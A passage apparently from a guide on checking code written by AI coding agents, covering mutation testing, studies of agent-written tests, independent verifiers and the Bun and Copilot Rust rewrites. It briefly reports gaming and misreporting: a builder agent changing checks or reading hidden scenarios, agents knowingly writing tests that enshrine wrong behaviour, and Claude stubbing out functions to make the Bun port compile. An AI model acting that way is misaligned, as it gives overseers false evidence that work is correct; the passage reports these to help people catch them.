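- If every frozen check passes, stop changing the code and run the sealed scenarios.
- If a guarantee still fails after three rounds, report it as violated and call a person.
- If the pass rate rises by less than half a percentage point in two successive rounds, stop early. *Does Fixing Break Security?* suggests this threshold, which for 200 scenarios means two rounds without a net gain.
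- If a repair breaks a guarantee that held before, return to the last good version. If it happens again, call a person.
- If the builder disputes a counterexample, a person decides.
- If the builder has changed a check or read a hidden scenario, discard the results and replace whatever it saw.

The person needs the counterexamples, the versions tried and the builder's reasons. Telling the agent to try harder rarely helps. When Codex gets stuck, Lopopolo's team asks what tool, rule or documentation it lacks, and has Codex add it. If three rounds don't fix Leila's double charge, the agent may lack only a log entry that shows which key the server looked up.

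## Measuring the tests that agents write for themselves

A coding agent doesn't write the hidden scenarios used to check its work, but it usually writes the tests in its own pull requests. A team that has stopped reading code is unlikely to read these tests either, so it has to measure how good they are. The usual measures are coverage, assertion strength and mutation score.

### One refund function, three measures

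Under a shop's returns policy, a customer who returns an item within 30 days gets back the price minus a return fee, but never less than zero. An agent writes this function and a test for it:

```
def refund(paid, fee, days):
    if days > 30:
        return 0
    if fee > paid:
        return 0
    return paid - fee

def test_refund():
    assert refund(100, 20, 10) is not None
    assert refund(100, 20, 40) is not None
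    assert refund(10, 20, 10) is not None
```

Coverage is the share of the program that the tests run. Line coverage counts lines, and branch coverage counts the possible outcomes of each decision, such as "late" and "not late". The three calls in the test reach every line and both outcomes of both decisions, so coverage is 100 percent by both measures. But the test would still pass if the function refunded a million pounds, because it checks only that the function returned something. Coverage is more informative when it is low, since tests cannot find a fault in a line they never run.

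Assertion strength measures how tightly an assertion constrains the result. `is not None` is weak because almost any result satisfies it, and `refund(100, 20, 10) == 80` is strong because only one does. A script can sort assertions this way without running any code, so researchers can apply the measure to thousands of projects. But the measure doesn't show whether the test uses the right inputs, or whether 80 is the right answer.

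To find the mutation score, a tool plants faults and counts how many the tests detect. It makes many copies of the program, called mutants, each with one small change, and runs the tests on every copy. *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* (2026) gives the usual definition: a test kills a mutant if it passes on the original program and fails on the mutant. The mutation score is the share of mutants that the tests kill. Here are five mutants of the refund function:

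| Planted fault | Effect on customers | Assertion that catches it |
|---|---|---|
| `paid - fee` becomes `paid + fee` | £120 back for a £100 item | `refund(100, 20, 10) == 80` |
| `fee > paid` becomes `fee < paid` | Nothing back for an ordinary return | `refund(100, 20, 10) == 80` |
| The first `return 0` becomes `return 1` | £1 back for a late return | `refund(100, 20, 40) == 0` |
| `days > 30` becomes `days >= 30` | Nothing back on day 30 | `refund(100, 20, 30) == 80` |
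| `fee > paid` becomes `fee >= paid` | None | None |

The agent's test kills none of the mutants, because they all still return a number. Its mutation score is zero despite full coverage. If the agent replaces `is not None` with the exact amounts for the same three inputs (80, 0 and 0), the test kills the first three mutants. The day-30 mutant survives even these stronger assertions, because none of them checks a return on day 30. Adding an assertion for that day kills the last mutant.

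No assertion can kill the last mutant, because it always returns the same result as the original function. The two take different routes through the code only when the fee equals the price, and then the original subtracts one from the other to get 0, while the mutant returns 0 directly. Engineers call this an equivalent mutant. The improved test scores 80 percent if the tool counts it and 100 percent if it doesn't. *AgentAssay* (2026) puts equivalent mutants in a separate set, but no tool can recognise all of them, so someone has to inspect the survivors or accept that a perfect score may be impossible. The last two mutants in the table both change `>` to `>=`, but only one of them costs a customer money, so the inspection has to consider what each change does and not just how it looks.

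Real bugs are often more complicated than a changed symbol, so mutation testing relies on the assumption, called the coupling effect, that tests which detect simple faults will also detect most complicated ones. The assumption helps less with missing code. If the agent left out the rule that refunds must go back to the original card, the tool has no line to change.

### Weak tests in agents' pull requests

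*All Smoke, No Alarm* (Banik, Chowdhury and Shamim, 2026) examined 86,156 test patches from five coding agents working on 2,807 public projects. Each patch consists of the changes that one pull request made to one test file. A script searched the added lines for assertions and sorted the patches into eight categories. In 80.2 percent of the patches, it found either no assertions or only weak ones, such as a check that a value exists.

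That figure probably makes the tests look worse than they are. If an agent renames a variable in a well-tested file, it adds no assertions, and the script counts the patch as weak. New files avoid this problem because the patch contains the whole file. Among these, the share with strong assertions ranged from 18 percent for OpenAI Codex to 67 percent for Claude Code. The pull requests all date from December 2024 to July 2025, and Codex supplied 65 percent of them, so the overall result depends heavily on one early agent. Strong assertions were also less common in patches for new features (18.2 percent) than in patches for bug fixes (25.6 percent).

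*Beyond Test Presence* (Jhanglani, Desai and colleagues, 2026) compared agents with people and found a much smaller problem than Banik and colleagues, who had not made that comparison. Among the assertions in Python test files that the paper's tool could classify, 85.4 percent of agents' were strong, compared with 88.1 percent of people's.

Both teams took agents' pull requests from the same public collection, AIDev, so the disagreement comes largely from what they counted. Suppose an agent writes ten test files. Eight contain no assertions, and the other two contain ten assertions each, nine of them strong. By the first team's method, 80 percent of the files are weak or empty, but by the second team's, 90 percent of the assertions are strong. A team that wants to know whether its tests check anything needs the file count, because the assertion count leaves out files that have none.

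The comparison with people is also unreliable. The tool searched for named functions such as `assertEqual`, but many Python programmers use the plain `assert` statement, as the refund test does. It recognised assertions in only 7 percent of the human files and 16 percent of a sample of agent files, and Jhanglani and colleagues concede that this invalidates a direct comparison. They also report that agents tried zero as an input more than twice as often as people did, and that neither group ever tried a negative number. The finding about negative numbers is almost certainly due to a flaw in the tool, which searched for the constant −1. Python's parser stores −1 as a minus sign applied to 1, so the search could never find it.

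*VeeReview* (Dautovi and Wu, 2026) attempted a more careful comparison by matching 1,454 agent pull requests with human ones from the same projects. The agents' requests were less likely to lack a suitable check. But the method, which relied partly on an LLM judge, agreed with human labels in only 4 to 60 percent of cases, depending on the kind of check, short of the 80 percent the researchers had required in advance. It is still unclear whether agents' everyday tests are weaker than people's.

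### Tests that run some other code

A strong assertion can still be unrelated to the code that the agent has just changed. *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (Dipongkor, Baral and colleagues, 2026) examined this in AIDev's Java and Python projects. Of 4,387 pull requests that changed program code, 49.6 percent also changed tests. For merged requests in projects that they could build, the researchers ran all the tests, then ran them again without the agent's test changes.

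The agent's tests increased coverage of its new lines in 35.9 percent of the Java requests and 22.5 percent of the Python ones. In some of the others, coverage could not increase because existing tests already ran every new line. This was common in Java but rare in Python. About three quarters of the Python requests without a gain added new tests, but those tests ran other code. The Java results come from only 64 requests in small projects, so the Python results, from 605 requests, deserve more weight.

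Error handling had some of the worst coverage. Of the new Python lines inside error-handling blocks, 81 percent never ran in any test. In the payment service from the earlier sections, these are the lines that run when Leila's train enters the tunnel. A team that can inspect only a few of an agent's tests should start with error handling.

### Do the tests help the agent?

Writing tests might still help an agent write better code, even if the tests are too weak to keep. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) analysed 5,000 attempts to fix real software issues. GPT-5.2 created new test files in 2.4 percent of its attempts and solved 71.8 percent of the issues, while Kimi K2 Thinking created them in 97.6 percent and solved 63.4 percent.

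Those models differ in many other ways, so Chen and colleagues also changed the instructions for four models and reran them on the same 500 issues. When asked to write new tests, GPT-5.2 solved 359 issues, the same number as before, although 27 newly solved issues replaced 27 that it no longer solved. When told not to create test files, Kimi K2 Thinking read 49 percent less text and solved 13 fewer issues. None of the four models' totals changed by a statistically significant amount.

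This does not prove that the tests are useless. For Kimi K2 Thinking, the results are compatible with anything from a loss of 6.4 percentage points to a gain of 1.2. Agents without new test files could still run the project's existing tests or try out a line of code directly. All the models date from 2025.

The contents of the test files suggest that the agents used them mainly to see what the code did, as programmers do when they print values. In attempts where it solved the issue and wrote test files, Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 20 print statements and only five assertions. Printing values can help with a repair, but if another agent breaks the code next month, nobody will notice unless they read the output. Protection against later breakage is the main reason to keep tests, but the study could not measure it because it ends when the agent submits its fix.

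### When writing tests is the whole job

Agents do much better when someone asks them for a full set of tests. In *Can Coding Agents Write and Transpile Unit Tests?*, Pasternak, Langley and colleagues (2026) removed the human-written tests from 240 open-source projects and had three recent agents write replacements. Claude Code's tests killed 82 percent of the mutants, Cursor's 78 percent and Codex's 72 percent, compared with about 63 percent for the original tests. The researchers discarded only mutants that failed to compile, so equivalent mutants may have lowered all four scores, but every set of tests was scored on the same mutants.

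The explicit request and the newer models probably explain much of the difference from the pull-request studies. The agents' lead also shrank as projects grew. On projects of 5,000 to 10,000 lines, Codex did about as well as the human authors, and most commercial software is far larger. Some of the lead came from the number of tests, since Claude Code wrote an average of 299 per project and Codex only 47.

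Pasternak and colleagues also replaced the body of every function with a stub that does nothing. Between 8 and 14 percent of the agents' tests still passed, as did 11 percent of the human-written tests. A test that passes on an empty program is worthless, but a test can fail on one and still check very little. In Python the stub returned `None`, so even the original refund test would have failed on it and counted as a real test.

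Scores were much lower in *TestSuiteBench* (Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026), which had six models write tests for 165 command-line applications from written specifications alone. Claude Opus 5, the model behind Claude Code's 82 percent, did best and killed 55.5 percent of the mutants. It mostly interpreted the specifications correctly: 96.1 percent of its tests passed on the correct program, and the programs it wrote from the same specifications passed 91.8 percent of the reference tests.

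The difference between 82 and 55.5 percent is probably due largely to the choice of faults. Pasternak and colleagues' tool made simple edits anywhere in the code, such as swapping a plus for a minus, and many such edits will make several tests fail at once. Egashira and colleagues designed each fault to break a single requirement and leave everything else working. 73 percent of these faults made exactly one reference test fail, out of a typical set of 679. A mutation score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what kind of faults the tool planted, and a team should not compare scores from different tools.

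The scores were low mostly because the agents left out combinations of inputs or checked too little. Uncertainty about the correct answers does not explain them, since GPT-5.6 Sol's mutation score rose only from 37.7 to 38.1 percent when it could also run the correct program. In one application, the planted fault produced a script for the wrong command shell. Claude's test requested the right script but checked only that the result was long and mentioned certain commands, which is not much stronger than checking `is not None`. Sion and April saw the same pattern in their smaller experiment. Pooling the tests of three models helped a little, but the combined tests still missed 41 percent of the faults.

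### Meta's tests for a single change

The tests so far are meant to stay in the project and guard against later mistakes. Meta also generates tests that it expects to throw away, to find a bug in the change that someone has just submitted. Becker, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta*, describe the method:

1. A language model reads the change, its title and its summary, infers what the change is meant to do and lists ways in which it could go wrong.
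2. The system plants a matching fault for each risk in the old version of the program.
3. It generates tests that pass on the old version and fail on the faulty copy.
4. It runs those tests on the new version. A failure shows that the change has altered some behaviour, which may or may not be intentional.
5. LLM judges and fixed rules discard likely false alarms, and a person decides which of the rest to send to the engineer.

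Suppose a change to the refund function is meant to waive the fee for members but might waive it for everybody. The system plants that fault in the old code, so that an ordinary refund becomes £100 instead of £80, and generates the assertion `refund(100, 20, 10) == 80` to catch it. If the new version also gives a non-member £100, the assertion fails. The engineer can then answer a question such as "An ordinary return used to refund £80 and now refunds £100. Is that expected?" without reading the test.

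Becker and colleagues compared five ways of generating tests, using 22,126 tests in all. The method above produced at least one test that passed on the old version and failed on the new one for 7.9 percent of changes. A simpler version, which treated the change as the fault without inferring its purpose, did so for 4.0 percent. Methods that generated tests with no knowledge of the change did so for between 1.6 and 3.6 percent.

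Almost all of these failures were false alarms, because most changes are supposed to alter something. Other false alarms came from faulty tests, such as those that required a particular number of calls to an internal function. The automated judges cut the work of human reviewers by about 70 percent. Between mid-September and the end of October 2025, the team contacted 41 engineers and confirmed eight bugs, four of which would have caused serious failures in production. Engineers needed at most a few minutes to dismiss a false alarm.

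Finding one real bug for every five messages is worthwhile if each message takes only a few minutes to deal with. That ratio is not a general accuracy rate, because the system ran only on changes that Meta had already flagged as risky, and people had picked the 41 cases from a much longer list. The results also don't show how many bugs the tests missed. The approach would suit a team that no longer reads code, since the question is about behaviour, but someone still has to know what the change was for. It also needs old behaviour to compare with, so it is of little use for an entirely new feature.

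### Sensitive tests with the wrong answers

A high mutation score shows that the tests are sensitive to changes in the program. It does not show whether the tests' expected answers are right, because mutation testing starts from a program that passes its tests and counts any change to that program as a fault.

Suppose the shop's policy had allowed 28 days and the agent had misread it as 30. The function would give a refund on day 30, and the assertion `refund(100, 20, 30) == 80` would pass. The improved test would still kill every mutant in the table except the equivalent one. If a later agent corrected the limit to 28, this assertion would fail, and an agent in a repair loop might well change the limit back to 30. The weaker original test would still have passed after the correction.

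Agents do write such tests, sometimes knowingly. Pasternak and colleagues examined records of 675 runs in which Codex wrote tests for existing code. In 11.1 percent, the finished tests contained a poorly chosen expected answer or an assertion too loose to check what it was meant to. In some of these runs, the agent recognised that the program's behaviour was wrong but still wrote a test that required it. Detecting any change to the bug would raise that test's mutation score. Someone has to look at the returns policy to find out that 30 should be 28.

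## Choosing an independent checker

A second agent could read the returns policy and notice that the limit should be 28 days, but calling it a "tester" doesn't ensure that it won't repeat the first agent's mistake.

### Five kinds of independence

Standards for critical software have long asked for verifiers who are separate from the developers in their methods, management and money. Sion and April adapt these requirements to agents. Counting context, information and model separately gives five kinds of independence, and a team can lose each one in its own way:

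- Context: the checker has no memory of the builder's work. A team loses this by typing "now write the tests" into the session in which the agent has just written the code.
- Information: the checker relies on the specification and never sees the builder's conclusions. A handover note that reads "retries work, all tests pass" can spoil this. In a pilot described by Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, the later agents in a chain could see the earlier agents' conclusions, and all they did was confirm them.
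- Model: the checker runs on a different language model. Two brand names do not guarantee this. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found that a Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong answer on 99.87 percent of the questions that both got wrong. The researchers knew of no published link between the two.
- Management: the builder cannot start, configure or stop the checker. If the builder's own script runs the tests, it can rerun a failing test until it passes.
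- Incentive: nothing rewards the checker for a pass. An agent with the instruction "get this merged tonight" has the same reason as the builder to overlook a failure.

Fresh sessions, separate accounts and careful instructions handle everything on this list except the model. Buying access to a second model is also easy, but finding out whether it makes different mistakes from the first requires measurement.

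### Twenty-seven programmers and one specification

The classic evidence on independence comes from human programmers. In the late 1970s, engineers proposed N-version programming, in which separate teams write the same program, all the versions run at once and the system uses the majority output. If two versions each fail on one input in 1,000 and their failures are independent, both fail on one input in a million. By the mid-1980s, Airbus was using a pair of such programs in the flap controls of its A310.

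Knight and Leveson tested the assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They had 27 students at two universities work separately from the same specification for a missile-defence program, which had to decide from radar points whether to launch an interceptor. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, because a shared set might have filtered out shared faults. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared their outputs with those of a trusted 28th program.

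Individually, the programs were very good. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 succeeded on more than 99.9 percent of the inputs. To find out how often they should have failed together by chance, call the failure rates *p*₁ to *p*₂₇:

P(none fails) = (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *p*₂₇)

P(exactly one fails) = P(none fails) × [*p*₁/(1 − *p*₁) + … + *p*₂₇/(1 − *p*₂₇)]

P(two or more fail) = 1 − P(none fails) − P(exactly one fails)

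If the programs had failed independently, their measured failure rates would have made two or more fail together on about 127 inputs in a million, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). Knight and Leveson observed 1,255 such inputs, about 100 standard deviations more than expected. On two of them, eight programs failed at once.

Four of the programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which makes no difference in exact arithmetic but does at limited precision. Others, when checking whether three points lie on a line, tested for an angle of zero and forgot that 180 degrees also makes a line. About half of the faults occurred in two or more programs. One explanation the researchers considered is that compilers and tests remove unusual mistakes and leave the ones people commonly make.

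Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA and his former students, who had promoted the method, blamed the result on a "casual programming process" and claimed that a more disciplined one had given different results. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that their critics had counted identical faults, whereas a vote fails when programs fail on the same input, whatever the reason. They also pointed to a NASA-led study of 20 programs from four universities, which used a process close to the critics' own and had one of the critics as a participant. That study also rejected the assumption that programs fail independently. In 2005 Lyu, who had been one of the critics, and his co-authors Cai and Vouk still called fault correlation a debatable topic in *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming*.

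Knight and Leveson had a much stronger argument on the narrow question. They claimed only that independence failed for their program, not that multiple versions were useless. They also remarked in their reply that if programmers are likely to make certain mistakes, the people who write the tests are likely to make them too. This point matters more for testing than for voting.

### Language models make the same mistakes

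*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with the original specification. It used five coding-agent products with 23 models, and each model wrote the program in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests. These programs did better than the students', since 27 of the 48 never failed on a million inputs. But two or more programs failed on the same input 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if they failed independently.

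The most common mistake was in finding the smallest circle that encloses three points. Many programs computed the circle that passes through all three, which can be much larger. For points at (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), the smallest enclosing circle has a radius of 5 and the circle through the points has a radius of 13. A program with this fault reports that the points don't fit inside a circle of radius 6. The fault appeared in all three languages and in programs by several vendors' agents.

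Voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 for single programs to 131 when Ron and colleagues took the majority output of every possible trio. Much of the gain came from outvoting one program that failed 10,469 times. Without it, single programs would have averaged about 173 failures. The worst trios failed 419 times, because two programs with the same fault outvote a correct third.

A broader study also found some benefit and a lot of overlap. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had 12 models solve 224 programming problems. A vote among five programs raised the share of fully correct results from 88 to 91 percent, which is 44 percent of the gain expected if the programs had failed independently. When all five programs came from one model, the vote achieved 24 percent of the gain expected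 from independent failures. Changing the prompt made almost no difference. Failures coincided even more on edge cases, where a team most needs its checker to catch what the builder missed. The models were mostly small or old, but newer ones may not be more diverse, since Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models were more likely to share wrong answers, even across companies.

Panels of LLM judges have this problem too. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families classify how pairs of sentences relate, and took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so by the formula for repeated runs of one scenario, the panel was equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent votes. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1 percent of the time, whereas nine equally accurate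 independent judges would almost never have agreed on a wrong answer.

Combining models can't help with a task that all of them get wrong. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) found that all the models failed on the same 7.9 percent of coding tasks, so no method of picking among their answers could have exceeded 92.1 percent accuracy. A team can get this figure for its own candidates only by running them all on the same tasks and counting the tasks that every candidate fails, because correlations between pairs of models don't reveal it.

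### A different model or a better one?

Suppose two checkers examine a false claim, such as "no retry creates a second transaction" for a program that charges Leila twice. If they accept false claims at rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and their errors have correlation *ρ*, the chance that both accept one is:

P(both accept) = *p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use this formula to separate accuracy from diversity. In one comparison, the correlation averaged 0.36 for two models from the same family and 0.26 for two from different families. If each checker accepts 10 percent of false claims, switching from the same family to different families lowers the share that both accept from 4.2 to 3.3 percent. Staying within one family but halving both error rates lowers it to 2.0 percent. In the actual data,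 choosing different families hardly mattered. The share that both accepted fell from 9.8 to 8.9 percent with one method of reading the models' internal activity and rose from 8.4 to 8.9 percent with another.

Accuracy also mattered most in a trial of code review. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 and Codex with GPT-5.5 review and rewrite each other's solutions to 116 programming problems without running them. Claude's review raised the share of Codex's solutions that passed from 71.6 to 89.7 percent, while Codex's review of its own solutions raised it to 84.5 percent. But when Codex reviewed Claude's solutions, the share that passed fell from 91.4 to 82.8 percent. Claude alone did slightly better than the best pairing at about half the price, $0.23 a task against $0.44. Codex's review could lower Claude's pass rate only because the reviewer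 could replace the program, which is another reason to have a verifier report failures and leave the repairs to the builder.

The best case for using a different model as the checker comes from Song, who planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, documentation and presentation scripts. Two fresh reviews by the model that wrote the material found 42.7 percent of the errors, while one such review plus one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7 percent. However, two reviews by GPT-5.4 came close to the mixed pair's result, and the difference could be chance, so GPT-5.4 may simply have been the better reviewer. Song also could not check the same-model records against the models' raw output. On code alone, the original model balanced real finds and false alarms slightly better than GPT-5.4.

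### Sion and April's experiment

Sion and April compared the builder's own tests with those of a separate verifier. They used three small Python services, each with ten requirements. They wrote one themselves, for documents and payments. Mistral Medium 3.5 wrote a room-booking service, and Qwen 3.7-Plus wrote an equipment-loan service. The services had 46 planted faults in total, each a single local change that passed the visible tests and failed the hidden ones.

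Claude Sonnet 5.5 built each service five times and wrote its own tests. A verifier then started in a fresh context. In its first phase, it wrote tests from the specification alone. In its second, it could read the program and received up to six mutants that its tests had missed, to write tests for. The researchers tried each phase separately, both together, and both together with GPT-5.5 as the verifier. The last column of the table shows how many of the 15 correct final programs the tests would have kept from release.

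| Who wrote the tests | Planted faults detected | Extra tokens per program | Correct programs blocked |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| The builder | 85.1% | none | 0 |
| Fresh Claude, specification only | 90.6% | 67,000 | 6 |
| Fresh Claude, with the code | 93.7% | 76,000 | 6 |
| Fresh Claude, both phases | 95.4% | 126,000 | 8 |
| GPT-5.5, both phases | 85.1% | 70,000 | 0 |

The main preregistered comparison was between the builder's tests and both phases together. The verifier did better on 11 faults, the builder on one, and they tied on 34. There was no difference on the loan service. The verifier's clearest gains were on code that the builder had written correctly but never tested. On the documents service, the builder's tests never caught faults that tied payment keys, or a user's place in a list of results, to a login session. The verifier caught these faults in 6 of 10 attempts. GPT-5.5 did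 worse than the fresh Claude on 13 of the 46 faults and better on none.

Fresh context may explain only part of the improvement. The verifier's only job was writing tests, it spent up to 126,000 extra tokens on them, and it received mutants that the builder never saw. No version of the experiment gave the builder the same budget and help in its original session. The result is therefore weaker evidence about independence than it first appears, though this may not matter to someone who only wants better tests, since a fresh session itself adds no expense.

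Reading the specification before the code also helped Claude notice a gap in the specification. The researchers had deliberately left five points open in the specification for documents and payments, including whether an empty payment key is valid. Claude raised that question in eight of the ten runs where it read the specification first and in none where it saw the code from the start, perhaps because the program's behaviour already looks like an answer. GPT-5.5 never raised any of the five points, even when it read the specification first. No verifier asked whether an administrator may read everyone's documents.

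Between 0.7 and 2.3 percent of the verifiers' tests were false oracles. Even this low rate matters, because one wrong test is enough to block a release. If each of 100 tests has a 0.7 percent chance of being wrong, there is about a 50 percent chance that at least one is. The table's counts of blocked programs exclude false alarms from the faulty test runner that a builder had exposed. To prevent such alarms, the researchers recommend that a test runner reject any test it cannot execute instead of counting it as a failure.

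The builder never produced a faulty program, so the experiment could not measure how often a verifier stops a bad release. All the detection figures are for planted faults, which may be easier or harder to find than an agent's own mistakes. The experiment also tested only one pair of models, so it could not establish whether GPT-5.5 did worse because it came from another provider or because it was worse at this job.

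### Who checks the checker?

The verifier is also a language model, so something has to check it too. If every checker needed another checker of the same kind, no amount of evidence would be enough.

Sion and April reply that a team needs to limit the damage a bad verifier can do, but doesn't need a perfect one. This is a good reply because checking a checker can be much easier than checking a program. When a team plants a fault in a program, it already knows what the tests should catch. The team can also run the tests on a program known to be good, where any test that fails is probably wrong. A person approves the guarantees in the Verification Contract, which stops the verifier from inventing requirements, and the builder can dispute a failure, which brings disagreements into the open.

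Checkers can also be tested without known answers. Gorbett and colleagues present a checker with a claim and its opposite on separate occasions. If two checkers each accept both "a retry after a new login creates a second transaction" and "a retry after a new login creates no second transaction", they share at least one error. This test does not detect a checker that consistently accepts the false claim and rejects the true one.

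A known-good program needs thorough checking before other programs are compared with it. Knight and Leveson trusted their 28th program after several million tests and a line-by-line review, but admitted that all 28 might still share a fault. Another shared fault would only have strengthened their argument. In a release decision, though, it would go undetected and the faulty program would pass. Sion and April's reference program happened to accept passwords made of characters that cannot be encoded, which the specification neither allows nor forbids. Tests that required programs to accept such passwords therefore looked valid, and they blocked correct programs in two runs.

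The reply to the regress is weakest when everyone misreads the specification. The refund function takes a number of days, and the policy promises a refund "within 30 days". Suppose the shop means 30 days from delivery, but the builder counts from the order. A customer orders on 1 March, receives the parcel on 8 March and returns it on 3 April. She is owed a refund because she returned the parcel 26 days after delivery, but the program denies it because 33 days have passed since the order.

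Planted faults won't reveal this, just as they wouldn't reveal the limit that should have been 28 days. A reference program written by another agent from the same sentence may well count from the order too. The builder has no reason to dispute tests that agree with it. Even the manager may approve the guarantee "no refund after 30 days", because it is also true on her reading. A verifier might ask when the 30 days begin, as Claude asked about empty keys, or it might not, as with the administrator. It would help most to show the manager the three dates and ask whether this customer gets a refund. She can answer in seconds, and her answer doesn't depend on how any agent read the policy.

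### A procedure for choosing

The following procedure puts the cheapest improvements first. The experiments support its order better than its exact numbers, which a team should adjust.

1. Set the stakes. If a failure would only be a nuisance, the builder's own tests may be enough, provided that they catch planted faults.
2. For anything that handles money, access or data that is hard to restore, add a verifier in a fresh session. Use the most capable model available, even if it is the builder's. Give it the specification and the public interface first and the code later, and run it from an account that the builder can't control.
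3. Put the candidates on trial. Plant about 40 faults of the kind that would hurt, and run each candidate's tests on the faulty copies and on a program that people trust. Count the faults caught and the false alarms.
4. Choose a second checker by what it adds. Suppose the first catches 34 of the 40 faults. Another session with the same model also catches 34, but only one of them is new. A model from another provider catches 31, and four are new. The other provider's model is the better second checker despite its lower score.
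5. Compare the price with the harm. In Xiang and colleagues' trial, Claude's review added about $0.25 to each task. If a check at that price catches one more serious fault per 1,000 changes, each catch costs $250, plus the time that people spend on false alarms. That is cheap for a double charge and expensive for a misaligned button.
6. Where a mistake would be serious and hard to undo, have someone who knows the business work out the expected results for a few concrete cases before any agent does. Choose cases on which two reasonable readings of the specification would disagree.
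7. Repeat the trial with new faults when either model changes. A checker that complemented last year's builder may share the new one's blind spots.

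## Using an existing program or a mathematical proof as the check

A team rewriting old refund software can check the new program against the old one, which already computes an amount for every return. This gives the team far more right answers than a manager could supply by deciding refunds one at a time. Some rules are also precise enough for a mathematical proof that the software follows them, and a small program can check that proof step by step. Neither check depends on a language model's opinion of the result.

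### Running the old program beside the new one

Differential testing means giving the same input to two programs and investigating every difference in their output. When a new program is tested against an old one, the old one serves as the test oracle, so nobody has to work out the expected answers.

A difference between two programs' outputs doesn't show which program is wrong, and sometimes the fault lies in the comparison. Runtime Verification, a company that specialises in checking software mathematically, compared C code from an operating-system kernel with its own rewrite in the language Rust, using a fuzzer, a tool that runs a program on large numbers of generated inputs. One mismatch led the engineers to a defect in the formula for the size of an image buffer, which multiplies bits per pixel by width by height in 32-bit arithmetic. For an image of 16,384 by 8,192 pixels with 32 bits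 each, the product is 2^32, which wraps round to zero, so the program would reserve no memory. The engineers also found that their test setup had compiled the C code without an option that the real kernel uses. After they fixed one porting mistake, the two versions agreed on all 54,019 runs.

### Bun's move to Rust

Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, gets over 22 million downloads a month. Its creator, Sumner, wrote it in Zig, a language that leaves memory management to the programmer, and grew tired of the resulting crashes and memory leaks. Rust's compiler rejects many of the mistakes that cause them. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes how he had Claude translate 535,496 lines of Zig into Rust in 11 days in May 2026. Anthropic owns Bun and employs Sumner, so he is not neutral, but he is unusually open about what went wrong.

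The translation depended on tests that already existed. Bun's tests are TypeScript programs that run on Bun, so they work whatever language Bun is written in. On Linux they made 1,386,826 assertions. The agents translated each file as literally as they could, and two fresh Claude sessions that saw only the change looked for faults. When the task was to make the code compile, Claude replaced troublesome functions with empty ones until Sumner changed the reviewers' instructions. He merged the new version once every test passed on six combinations of operating system and processor, with none skipped or deleted. Before merging, he also checked that the tests were really running and read a lot of the new code beside the old.

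These tests compare the two versions only where somebody had written an assertion, and 19 known regressions (things that used to work and no longer did) got past them. Most came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently:

- In Zig, the condition inside an assertion runs in every build. The Rust counterpart that Claude chose disappears from release builds, and one such condition also added a file to a list that Bun needed for reloading web pages. Debug builds worked, so tests on those could not have caught the fault.
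- Old Bun ignored a stray last byte in certain text data. New Bun crashed on it.
- One command printed the name of the package `oxfmt` as `oxfmtr`, because a formatting marker leaked into the text.

Feeding generated inputs to both versions would probably have exposed the stray-byte crash, since old Bun returned text and new Bun stopped.

Another regression began with a bug in the reference. The Zig code could write just past the end of a list, and Claude copied the bug into the Rust port. It had been almost impossible to trigger in Zig, because a project needed about 8.4 million long filenames. But the port also left a placeholder number in the code, which lowered the threshold to 270,272, and real projects reached that. When they did, Rust stopped the program instead of letting it overwrite memory.

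Claude Code has run on the new Bun since 17 June. Willison confirmed this by finding the names of 563 Rust source files in his installed copy. Sumner reports that it starts 10 percent faster on Linux but that otherwise "barely anyone noticed". After the merge, the team did 11 rounds of security review and used a fuzzer to run Bun's parsers 100 billion times. The fuzzing led to about 15 more pull requests. By July the new version had fixed 128 bugs that the old one still had. If a comparison of outputs had flagged any of those fixes, someone would have had to recognise the difference as an improvement.

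### GitHub's piece-by-piece rewrite

Sumner replaced everything at once because a gradual rewrite needs temporary code to join the old and new parts. GitHub chose a gradual rewrite despite this when it moved the software that runs its Copilot agent from TypeScript to Rust. InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) reports more than 800,000 lines in about 14.5 weeks, in 128 pull requests, while GitHub kept shipping releases. An interface called N-API let the TypeScript and Rust parts call each other. When a test fails during a gradual rewrite, the first place to look is the part that has just moved. When Sumner began testing, a fault could have been anywhere in a million new lines.

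In *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot*, Toub (2026) writes that a rewrite of this size wasn't affordable before agents. Jovanović (2026) notes in *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* that headlines credited one engineer and $120,000 in tokens. But the project also relied on human review. At ten lines a minute, one person would need about 33 working weeks to read 800,000 lines, more than twice the length of the project. Unless GitHub had several people reading full time, its reviewers must have relied heavily on the automated tests.

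### An operating system with no human-written code

In *TinyMonOS*, Monperrus (2026) gave Claude an empty repository and asked for a small operating system. He then asked for a C compiler, an assembler and a linker to build it, and wrote none of the project's code himself. Together, these three tools turn source code into a file that a processor can run.

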